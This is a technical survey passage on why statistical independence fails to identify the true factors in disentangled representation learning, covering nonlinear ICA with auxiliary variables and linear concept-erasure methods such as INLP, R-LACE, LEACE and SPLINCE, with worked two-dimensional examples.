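6. Calculate what the task label alone reveals about S. If the two labels agree 80% of the time, a representation that is useful for the task will let a probe reach about 80%, even if nothing else about S remains. Roy and Boddeti trained an encoder to distinguish animals from vehicles while hiding which of ten classes an image belonged to, and gave 10% as the ideal score for the probe. But knowing only that an image shows one of six kinds of animal or one of four kinds of vehicle is enough to guess the class 20% of the time. Balancing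 the probe's data, as Elazar and Goldberg did, removes this advantage when the classes allow it.
7. Report task accuracy next to leakage, including accuracy on the examples where the usual correlation is reversed. An encoder that outputs a constant would pass every other step.

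## Why independence does not identify the true factors

Even when the components of a representation are fully independent, they may not match the factors that generated the data. The simplest example has two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two components:

z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2,  z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The joint density of the factors is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so z₁ and z₂ have the same joint density as the factors and are also independent. But z₁ and z₂ each mix both factors equally. If s₁ rises by 1 while s₂ stays fixed, z₁ and z₂ both rise by 0.71.

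A shuffling discriminator therefore does no better than chance on either pair, however large the network is. The reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because the decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer. The same is true for every other rotation angle, so infinitely many representations satisfy the objective equally well.

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. In practice, researchers relax this definition to allow the factors to be recovered in any order and on any scale. The relaxed definition still rules out a 45-degree rotation, because it mixes the factors together. The problem is clearest when the factors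 are independent and normal, as many VAEs, including FactorVAE, assume.

### Linear mixtures of non-normal factors

Rotation is detectable when the factors are not normally distributed. Suppose each factor is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The rotated pair (z₁, z₂) then takes four values: (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41), (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0). The components are uncorrelated, but exactly one of them is always zero. A quarter of the shuffled vectors are (0, 0), which never occurs among the unshuffled ones, so a discriminator can easily detect the dependence.

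Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this holds for linear mixtures in general. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) states his result, independence recovers the true factors, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for factors with smooth densities. With two factors, it runs as follows:

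1. Transform the data linearly so that the measurements are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Apart from reflections, the only remaining unknown is a rotation by some angle θ.
2. Write the log-density of the rotated components as ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-densities of the factors, s₁ = z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ and s₂ = −z₁sin θ + z₂cos θ.
3. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, this log-density is a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂, so its derivative with respect to both must be zero. That derivative is sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)].
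4. One possibility is that sin θ cos θ = 0. The angle is then a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the components or changes their signs.
5. Otherwise ℓ₁″(s₁) = ℓ₂″(s₂) for all values of s₁ and s₂. Since the two factors vary separately, both sides must equal the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both factors are normal.

Methods like FastICA can separate linear mixtures without an adversary because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. For example, excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a normal variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. Adding two independent uniform factors with equal weight brings it to −0.6. These methods can therefore recover the factors by searching for the directions in which the data look least normal.

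### Independent components from almost any data

Nonlinear mixtures have no such guarantee. In 1952 Georges Darmois gave a recipe for turning two dependent variables into two independent ones, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. For measurements x₁ and x₂, let

z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first component, z₁, is the percentile of x₁. The second, z₂, is the percentile of x₂ among examples with the same x₁. That percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so z₂ is independent of z₁.

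For example, let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, scaled to standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. Then z₁ = Φ(x₁), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Given x₁, the second pixel is normal with mean 0.8x₁ and standard deviation 0.6, so z₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.4, both components are 0.84. Together they determine both pixels, so a decoder can reconstruct the image exactly. But z₁ depends only on the brightness of one pixel, which is not an underlying factor of the image.

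With more measurements, each new component is the percentile of the next measurement given all the earlier ones. The construction requires little beyond continuous data. It can start from any pixel, or from any smooth invertible transformation of the whole image, and each choice gives a different set of independent components. Assuming that the factors are not normal no longer helps identify them, because a further function can give each component any continuous distribution.

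Brakel and Bengio nevertheless separated nonlinear mixtures, but features of their experiments other than independence helped rule out wrong solutions. Their decoder for post-nonlinear mixtures had the same structure as the true mixing. FastICA, a linear method, scored high on the two-layer mixture, which suggests that the mixture was close to linear.

### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied this argument to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of d > 1 factors, with any distribution that has a density of the form p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the support of z onto itself, with two properties:

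- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j and almost every u, so that every output depends on every factor.
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u in the support, so that f(z) has the same distribution as z.

The proof reduces every case to the rotation of normal variables:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
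3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. The outputs are still independent standard normal variables, but each depends on every factor. There are infinitely many such matrices.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

If two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 have values 0.84 and 0.50, the corresponding standard normal values are 1 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back to uniform values gives 0.76 and 0.76. If the first factor then falls to 0.50 and the second stays the same, both outputs fall to 0.50. Comon's result would make these factors identifiable if the mixture were linear, but f is nonlinear.

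Suppose a decoder G produces the data from z. A second decoder that inverts f and then applies G produces the same data from f(z). A representation that separates the factors of one model mixes those of the other. No method that learns only from the data can identify the true model, even with unlimited examples.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data and models, so it does not rule out success on a particular data set. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have. A network might also learn the true factors more easily than a mixture of them. For instance, a VAE's encoder adds independent noise to each component, usually in different amounts. Rotating the representation makes the noise correlated, which this encoder cannot produce. Some axes therefore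 score better than others on the VAE's objective, which may help explain why FactorVAE performs as well as it does. But the axes that score best are not guaranteed to be the true factors.

### How much the objective matters in practice

To test how well such preferences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of images with known factors, such as toy cars seen from different angles. They compared six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They trained each method with six penalty weights and 50 random seeds per weight, using the same network architecture throughout. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to eight data sets and more than 14,000 models.

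On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty weight together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A good seed often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a better setting and a bad seed, and no method was consistently best.

Successful runs are also hard to recognise without knowing the true factors. All the disentanglement scores depend on those factors, so Locatello and colleagues tested four quantities that don't: the reconstruction error, the VAE's penalty, its overall objective and the estimated total correlation. None reliably predicted the scores. They also tried choosing settings in one case and reusing them in others. With a new random seed but the same data set and score, the chosen setting matched or beat a random model 81.9% of the time. This fell to 59.6% on a different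 data set, and to 52.7%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

Disentanglement scores can rank the same models differently. A FactorVAE model and a model from another method looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one component at a time. The FactorVAE model scored higher (0.66 versus 0.33) on the gap in mutual information between a factor's best and second-best components, but lower (0.77 versus 0.94) on a score based on how many factors each component helps to predict.

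The study also found that the penalties often failed to make the parts of the representation less dependent on each other. Most of these methods penalise dependence between the parts of noisy samples from the encoder, but users usually take the encoder's mean output as the representation. As the penalty weight rose in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, total correlation fell for the samples but rose for the means. FactorVAE's means also became more dependent, though less strongly.

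Noise can produce this result by hiding dependence. Suppose two components always have the same mean, which varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The means then have a correlation of 1, but the samples have a correlation of only about 0.01. Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation from means and covariances alone, so they could have missed nonlinear dependence, but the correlation they found in the means is real.

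### Learning from an additional variable

One way to recover the factors is to observe another variable, u, that changes their distributions. In the rotation example, suppose the data come from two periods, and u records which. Both factors have variance 1 in the first period, but s₁ has variance 4 in the second. The rotated components are independent in the first period and have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Requiring independence within each period therefore rules out the rotation. If only the means of the factors changed between periods, the rotated components would stay independent in both, so u would not help rule out the rotation.

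Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved a result of this kind for nonlinear mixtures in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. The auxiliary variable u could be the time of a measurement, the previous measurement or a class label. They assume that the factors sᵢ are independent of one another given u, so that log p(s|u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u), and that the mixing function is smooth and invertible.

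Their method trains a discriminator to tell true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u comes from a random other example. The log-odds that it assigns to a true pair must have the form

r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u),

where the encoder computes the components hᵢ(x) and each ψᵢ is a small network. The encoder and discriminator minimise the same classification loss, so this is not a minimax game. The encoder helps the discriminator instead of trying to defeat it. The components must carry information about u, whereas domain-adversarial training would remove that information.

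The sum in this formula is what separates the factors. With unlimited data, the best log-odds equal log p(x|u) − log p(x). Expressed in terms of the true factors, this is Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u) − log p(s). Let y be the vector of learned components, and write each true factor as a function vᵢ(y). The discriminator's output is a sum of separate functions of the components, so its derivative with respect to any two different components, yⱼ and yₖ, must be zero. This gives

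Σᵢ [ qᵢ″(vᵢ, u) (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′(vᵢ, u) ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ ] = c(y),

where the primes are derivatives with respect to the factor, and c(y) does not depend on u. For n factors, the left side contains 2n unknown quantities, two for each factor. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the equations for 2n others eliminates c(y) and leaves 2n equations. If these are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. In particular, (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) = 0, so no factor can depend on two components.

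The method therefore recovers each factor up to order and an invertible function of that factor alone. For n factors, it needs at least 2n + 1 values of u (11 for five factors), and u must affect the factors in sufficiently varied ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider this last assumption the only one that is clearly not weak or natural. The assumption fails, for example, if u changes only the variance of normally distributed factors. By a weaker theorem, the method then recovers linear mixtures of functions of the factors, such as their squares, and linear ICA may be able to separate them. The factors must also be independent once u is known, which is unlikely if, for example, u is calculated from x.

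In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to VAEs by letting the prior depend on u. They proved that a VAE is never identifiable if its prior does not depend on such a variable. With a suitable prior p(z|u), the model recovers the factors up to their order and a function applied to each one. Exceptions include normal factors when only their means change with u, as in the rotation example.

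In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, the components learned by Khemakhem and colleagues' model had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors, but they did not use the segment labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that extra information. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error, although their experiments suggested that recovery was possible with such observations too.

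High classification accuracy does not show that a method has recovered the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which one measurement alone revealed the time segment. An earlier method, which trains a network to classify segments, reached high accuracy without separating the factors. Their VAE avoided this shortcut because it had to model the whole distribution of the data.

### Paired examples and restricted mixing

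Pairs of examples can supply similar information. Suppose two examples share s₁ but differ in s₂, say (1, 0) and (1, 1). The 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which differ in both components. Requiring one component to stay the same across such pairs therefore rules out the rotation.

However, these pairs do not remove the reference ambiguity that Szabó and colleagues described, since an encoder could still reverse the sign of s₂ whenever s₁ is negative. Adding pairs that share s₂ but differ in s₁ would expose this reversal. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies a related case, in which two or more different views of the same factors make them identifiable.

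Another approach is to limit the mixing function, for example to linear maps. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites a result that independence identifies the factors, again up to trivial changes, if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles between small movements. But Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their 2023 review that smooth conformal maps form a very restricted class in three or more dimensions. If the map must also preserve distances, it can only rotate, reflect and shift the factors. Researchers are therefore looking for weaker limits, such as letting each factor affect only a few measurements. Real data may not satisfy any of these limits.

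### When the true factors are correlated

So far the true factors have been independent, which at least makes them one of the solutions. If they are dependent, an independence objective rejects them. Suppose a data set of body images has two factors, height s₁ and weight s₂, both scaled to standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. A representation that outputs exactly these factors has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats. An alternative has none:

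z₁ = s₁,  z₂ = (s₂ − 0.8s₁)/0.6.

Both representations determine height and weight, so an ideal decoder reconstructs the images equally well from either. Any positive coefficient on total correlation therefore favours the alternative over the true factors. With a coefficient of 35, which worked well for FactorVAE, the penalty on the true factors would be 18 nats.

The second component of the alternative is weight relative to other people of the same height, which may be useful but is different from weight itself. Increasing z₁ by 1 with z₂ fixed raises height by one standard deviation and weight by 0.8, so a user who tried to edit height alone would also change weight. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) makes the general point that Darmois's construction produces independent components even when the original factors were dependent, so finding independent components is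 not evidence that the true factors were independent.

Auxiliary variables can help here too, because methods that use them require the factors to be independent only after the auxiliary variable u is known. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. If they are independent at each age, a method that uses age as u can treat them as separate factors, while a method that enforces overall independence cannot. Hyvärinen and colleagues also describe an extension that lets the factors remain dependent after u is known, if u does not change the form of this dependence.

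*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tested whether dependent factors could be recovered without forcing them to be independent. It generated data from binary concepts linked by a random causal graph, so the probability of one concept depended on others. It then trained a model on the data and fitted linear probes to the model's representations. For five concepts, the probes needed representations with only 10 dimensions, whereas an earlier theory required 32. Because the probes were trained with concept labels, this result shows that the concepts could be read linearly from the representations, but it does not show that each component matched one concept.

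### Recent results for concepts in language models

The same distinction limits what *Concept Component Analysis* proves about language models. Its main theorem identifies concepts only up to a linear mixture, and the paper describes recovering individual concepts as much harder. The theory also assumes approximate invertibility, meaning that little uncertainty about the concepts remains. The paper measured this uncertainty for 27 pairs of contrasting concepts in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that it fell steadily as the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This supports the assumption for those concepts, but the models are small by current standards.

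Linear ICA could in principle undo the remaining mixture if its assumptions hold. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists them: the concepts must be independent and non-normal, the mixing must be linear and must not merge different combinations of concepts, and there can be no more concepts than measured features. Concepts in text are often not independent. For instance, a passage about medicine is more likely than average to have a formal tone. Methods that look for more concepts than the model has dimensions violate the last assumption and need different ones, such as that only a few concepts are active at a time.

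*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still describes auxiliary information as a central way to restore identifiability. For text, this information u might be a document's topic or source. But every such identifiability guarantee depends on how the data arose. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) points out that these guarantees usually assume that the true process belongs to the family of models under study. Nobody knows whether a fixed set of concepts generates text, let alone whether those concepts satisfy a theorem's conditions.

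These difficulties apply to finding concepts without labels. When a concept has labels, a linear mixture is much less of a problem, because a linear classifier can learn which combination of components predicts the concept.

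## Removing a concept from the reach of linear classifiers

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a concept has been removed from a representation, because nobody can find the best neural adversary for a given encoder. Restricting the adversary to linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, removes this obstacle. With a standard loss such as cross-entropy, finding the best weights is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Linear algebra is also enough to enforce the condition under which even the best linear classifier fails.

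Linear methods for concept erasure leave the encoder unchanged. They remove the concept S by applying a linear map to fixed representations, such as those of a pretrained language model. They need no task loss, and one set of erased representations can serve many tasks. The restriction to linear classifiers has some practical basis, since the last layer of most neural classifiers is linear.

### Linear guardedness means equal class means

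A representation Z linearly guards S if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor of S from Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the mean of Z is the same for every value of S.

Suppose first that the means are equal. A linear predictor outputs b + w·z. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average output, b + w·E[Z|S]. With equal means, this average output is the same for both classes, so a predictor that always outputs it does at least as well as the linear one.

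Conversely, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant one under cross-entropy loss. The best constant predictor has w = 0 and gives S = 1 its overall probability p. The gradient of the loss with respect to w must be zero there, and it equals

E[(p − S)Z] = −Cov(Z, S) = −p(1 − p)(E[Z|S=1] − E[Z|S=0]).

So the covariance is zero and the class means are equal.

Applying a map z → Pz + b multiplies the representation's covariance with S by P, so the new representation is linearly guarded exactly when P Cov(Z, S) = 0. If S is binary, Cov(Z, S) is a single vector c, and P has to eliminate only one direction, even if the representation has thousands of dimensions. If S has k values, P has to eliminate at most k − 1 directions. The first widely used method appeared before this result and removed far more directions.

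### INLP: deleting one classifier's direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, the repeated deletion that Kumar and colleagues later criticised. INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict S. Call its weight vector w.
2. Replace every z with z − w(w·z)/(w·w), which deletes the component along w. The classifier now gives every example the same score.
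3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it can't beat a majority guess.

Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so after n rounds with a binary S, the combined map is an orthogonal projection that removes n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. They labelled words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral according to their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier separated the male- and female-biased words perfectly before INLP. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-chosen directions instead, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%.

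A network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. A kernel classifier, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so anyone who tested with it alone would have concluded that gender had been removed.

They also applied INLP to vectors that BERT, an early language model, had produced from 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly. After 300 INLP classifiers, the gap (a root mean square over professions) fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy in predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

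Some of that loss was avoidable. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved for linear regression that INLP can delete more directions than necessary. To see why in two dimensions, let S be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Let their covariance with S be c = (1, 0), so the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

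The mean of z₂ is the same in both classes, but z₂ still helps a classifier because it is correlated with z₁, and subtracting half of it from z₁ removes some of the noise. The best linear predictor has weights w = Σ⁻¹c = (2/3, −1/3), where Σ is the covariance matrix. INLP deletes this direction and keeps (z₁ + 2z₂)/√5, whose class means are still −0.45 and 0.45. A second round deletes that too and leaves nothing, although deleting z₁ alone would have been enough to make the class means equal.

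In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) likewise found in practice that a single projection along the difference between the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on a test of biased word associations, but adding random projections to the single one produced a similar improvement. This suggests that INLP's extra rounds helped by removing dimensions in general, not by finding subtler traces of gender.

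### R-LACE: a game between a classifier and a projection

INLP only ever trains classifiers to succeed, and then deletes what they used. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues instead stated linear erasure as a minimax objective:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(sₙ, θ·Pzₙ).

The classifier's weights θ minimise the loss ℓ, and the matrix P maximises it. P must be an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, and the user chooses the smallest k that works. This is the same game as in gradient reversal, with the single matrix P in place of the encoder.

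For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, P = I − ccᵀ/(c·c), which removes the covariance direction c. The regression loss then equals the variance of S, so the predictor does no better than always guessing the mean of S. In the two-dimensional example, P maps (z₁, z₂) to (0, z₂).

Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for logistic regression. Projection matrices are hard to optimise over because they don't form a convex set. For example, averaging the projection that keeps only z₁ with the one that keeps only z₂ gives a matrix that halves both, which is not a projection. Their method, R-LACE, therefore allows every weighted average of projections of a given rank. These are the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that sum to that rank. R-LACE alternates gradient steps on θ and P, and after each step on P it moves P to the nearest allowed matrix.

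With the logistic loss, the relaxed game is not convex–concave, contrary to the paper's description, because the loss is convex in P as well as in θ, and P has to maximise it. Optimisation methods handle convex–concave games well, but without that structure R-LACE has no guarantee of reaching the optimum. It came close in the experiments.

Removing one dimension from the GloVe vectors with R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy close to 50%, whereas the classifier was still above chance after INLP had removed 20. The table shows results for the biographies, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

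| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fixed | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| with INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| with INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| with R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on professions | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| with R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| BERT, fine-tuned with gradient reversal | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

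R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy. Gradient reversal failed. Its adversary, a network with one hidden layer, fell to near-chance accuracy during training, but a new classifier recovered gender almost perfectly. The gap is harder to interpret, because in the fine-tuned model R-LACE lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 97% to 55% but barely changed the gap.

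### LEACE: the smallest change that works

The result about equal means makes the game unnecessary. Since P only has to satisfy P Cov(Z, S) = 0, the remaining question is which such map changes the representation least. Belrose and colleagues minimise

E‖PZ + b − Z‖² subject to Cov(PZ + b, S) = 0,

and solve it in closed form. The method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, has three stages. It first whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It then deletes the directions that covary with S, and finally reverses the whitening. For a binary S and data with mean zero, this simplifies to a formula that is easy to compare with the other methods:

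- INLP, one round: z − w(w·z)/(w·w)
- Orthogonal projection: z − c(c·z)/(c·c)
- LEACE: z − c(w·z)/(w·c)

LEACE moves each example along the covariance direction c, by an amount it computes from the best predictor w. In the example, w·z = (2z₁ − z₂)/3 and w·c = 2/3, so LEACE subtracts their ratio, z₁ − z₂/2, from the first coordinate and outputs (z₂/2, z₂). The mean squared change is the variance of what it subtracts, 2 + 2/4 − 1 = 1.5.

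| Method | Output | Covariance with S | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (z₁ + 2z₂)/5 × (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, z₂) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (z₂/2, z₂) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on the line z₁ = 0, but the output doesn't have to lie on that line. LEACE replaces z₁ with its best linear prediction from z₂, which is z₂/2. This is allowed because z₂ has no covariance with S. The same reasoning applies to each coordinate separately, so LEACE minimises the squared distance however the directions are weighted.

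The outputs (0, z₂) and (z₂/2, z₂) contain the same information. A new linear classifier can do equally well on either if training doesn't penalise large weights. The smaller change matters mainly when the erased vectors go into layers trained on the original vectors.

On the biographies, LEACE brought linear gender classifiers exactly to chance by removing one dimension, and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The representations were equally guarded in both cases, so guardedness alone doesn't make a classifier treat the groups alike.

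LEACE saves more dimensions over INLP when a concept has many values. To remove a word's part of speech, which had 18 values in the data, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions of BERT's representation. INLP deleted 360 over twenty rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

LEACE's map can lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). Belrose and colleagues found that this growth could become excessive when they erased a concept at every layer of a language model. They fixed it by averaging the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix. Any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy P Cov(Z, S) = 0 also satisfies it, so the result stays guarded.

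If the true value of S is known for every data point, Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller change. It predicts Z from S by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. In the example, this gives (z₁ − S, z₂), with a mean squared change of 1.

A common way of steering generative models removes the component of an internal representation along a concept's direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the data have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. The paper also derives maps that reverse a concept instead of erasing it, by requiring the new representation's covariance with S to be −Cov(Z, S). In the two-dimensional example, the smallest such change gives (z₂ − z₁, z₂).

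### What equal means leave behind

Equal class means make a representation mean-independent of the concept, but it can still depend on the concept in other ways. Let S be a fair coin flip, and let z be −1 or 1 with equal probability when S = 0, and −3 or 3 with equal probability when S = 1. Both classes have mean 0, but their variances are 1 and 9. Logistic regression on z gives S = 1 a probability of 0.5 for every example, while a quadratic classifier that predicts S = 1 whenever z² > 4 is always right.

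Predicting S = 1 when z > 2 is right 75% of the time, so even a linear threshold beats chance here. The theorem still holds, because it covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Someone can find the threshold by searching for it directly, though not by training with a convex loss. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had defined guardedness by accuracy in 2020, and equal means do not guarantee guardedness in that sense.

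In real representations, nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of a concept after it has been hidden from linear ones. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored between 0.54 and 0.55, while small neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

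The linear scores are slightly above 0.5 because the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. The class means of new data still differ slightly, and this difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. A linear probe tested on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is not evidence about new data.

Kernel methods and other nonlinear erasers, such as the one Saillenfest proposes in *MUtE* (2026), aim for full independence. Most of them lack guarantees like those of LEACE, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

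### How a linear classifier's predictions can reveal the concept

Even if every later model is linear, its predictions can still depend on S in a way that a linear classifier could detect. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that whether this can happen depends on how many classes the later model has.

With two classes, a linear model's prediction depends only on which side of a flat boundary the representation z lies. Anyone who guesses the concept S from that prediction is using the same boundary as a linear classifier for S, so the prediction gives them no more information about S than a linear classifier could get from z directly.

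The theorem assumes guardedness against a simplified linear classifier that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. Testing against this classifier is closer to measuring accuracy than cross-entropy, and equal means do not guarantee this kind of guardedness. In the coin-flip example, a two-class model with its boundary at z = 2 outputs "above" only when S = 1, so its predictions reveal S.

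With more classes, leakage is possible even under the usual definition. Suppose four equally common clusters are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Let S be 1 for the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 for the other two. Both classes of S have mean (0, 0), so S is linearly guarded. But a four-class linear model can predict the cluster perfectly by using the four centres as its weight vectors, and its prediction then determines S.

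The model's four scores are linear in z, so they are still guarded. The concept leaks when the model picks the largest score, which is a nonlinear step. Earlier researchers overlooked this step when they assumed that a linear final layer could not recover an erased concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions that each contain a single value of S. The theorem proves that a leaking classifier exists, but not that training on a useful task would produce one. Still, a classifier that predicts 28 professions can use many more boundaries than this example needs.

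### Preserving what the task needs

LEACE minimises the total change to the representation without regard to which parts a task uses, so it can weaken the evidence about a task label Y that is correlated with the concept. Holstege and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint:

P Cov(Z, S) = 0 and P Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y).

A projection can remove a representation's covariance with the concept while keeping its covariance with the task label. Exactly one such projection provably makes the smallest mean squared change to the representation, and this method is known as SPLINCE. It fails when the two covariances point in the same direction, because no map can then delete one and keep the other.

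In the two-dimensional example, let Cov(Z, Y) be (1, 1). LEACE reduces it to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE must map (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it outputs (z₂, z₂). The mean squared change is 2.

Holstege and colleagues report that when concept and task were strongly correlated, SPLINCE tended to preserve more accuracy than earlier methods, both on average and for the worst-off group. They tested this on the biographies and on detecting toxic text in several languages. In language models, SPLINCE reduced gender stereotypes while keeping factual information about gender.

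However, SPLINCE's output in the example still contains only z₂, like LEACE's. More generally, for a binary concept both methods delete the same direction, so a linear classifier fully retrained on the erased data without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after either method. He and colleagues confirmed this on chest X-rays, where the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE must therefore help only when the later layers stay fixed, or when a penalty on large weights makes the scale of each feature matter.

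*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE and SPLINCE from the same covariance-based objective, and the two methods differ only in whether that objective includes the task.

### Hidden overall but visible within each class

Preserving the task also creates a conflict that no projection can resolve. Suppose Y and S are balanced binary variables that agree 80% of the time, and a linear score for Y averages 0 when Y = 0 and d when Y = 1. If the score doesn't otherwise depend on S, it averages 0.8d among examples with S = 1 and 0.2d among those with S = 0. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the score separates the task classes equally well in both groups, it must average 0.6d lower for S = 1 than for S = 0 among examples with the same Y. Anyone who knows Y can then use the score to predict S.

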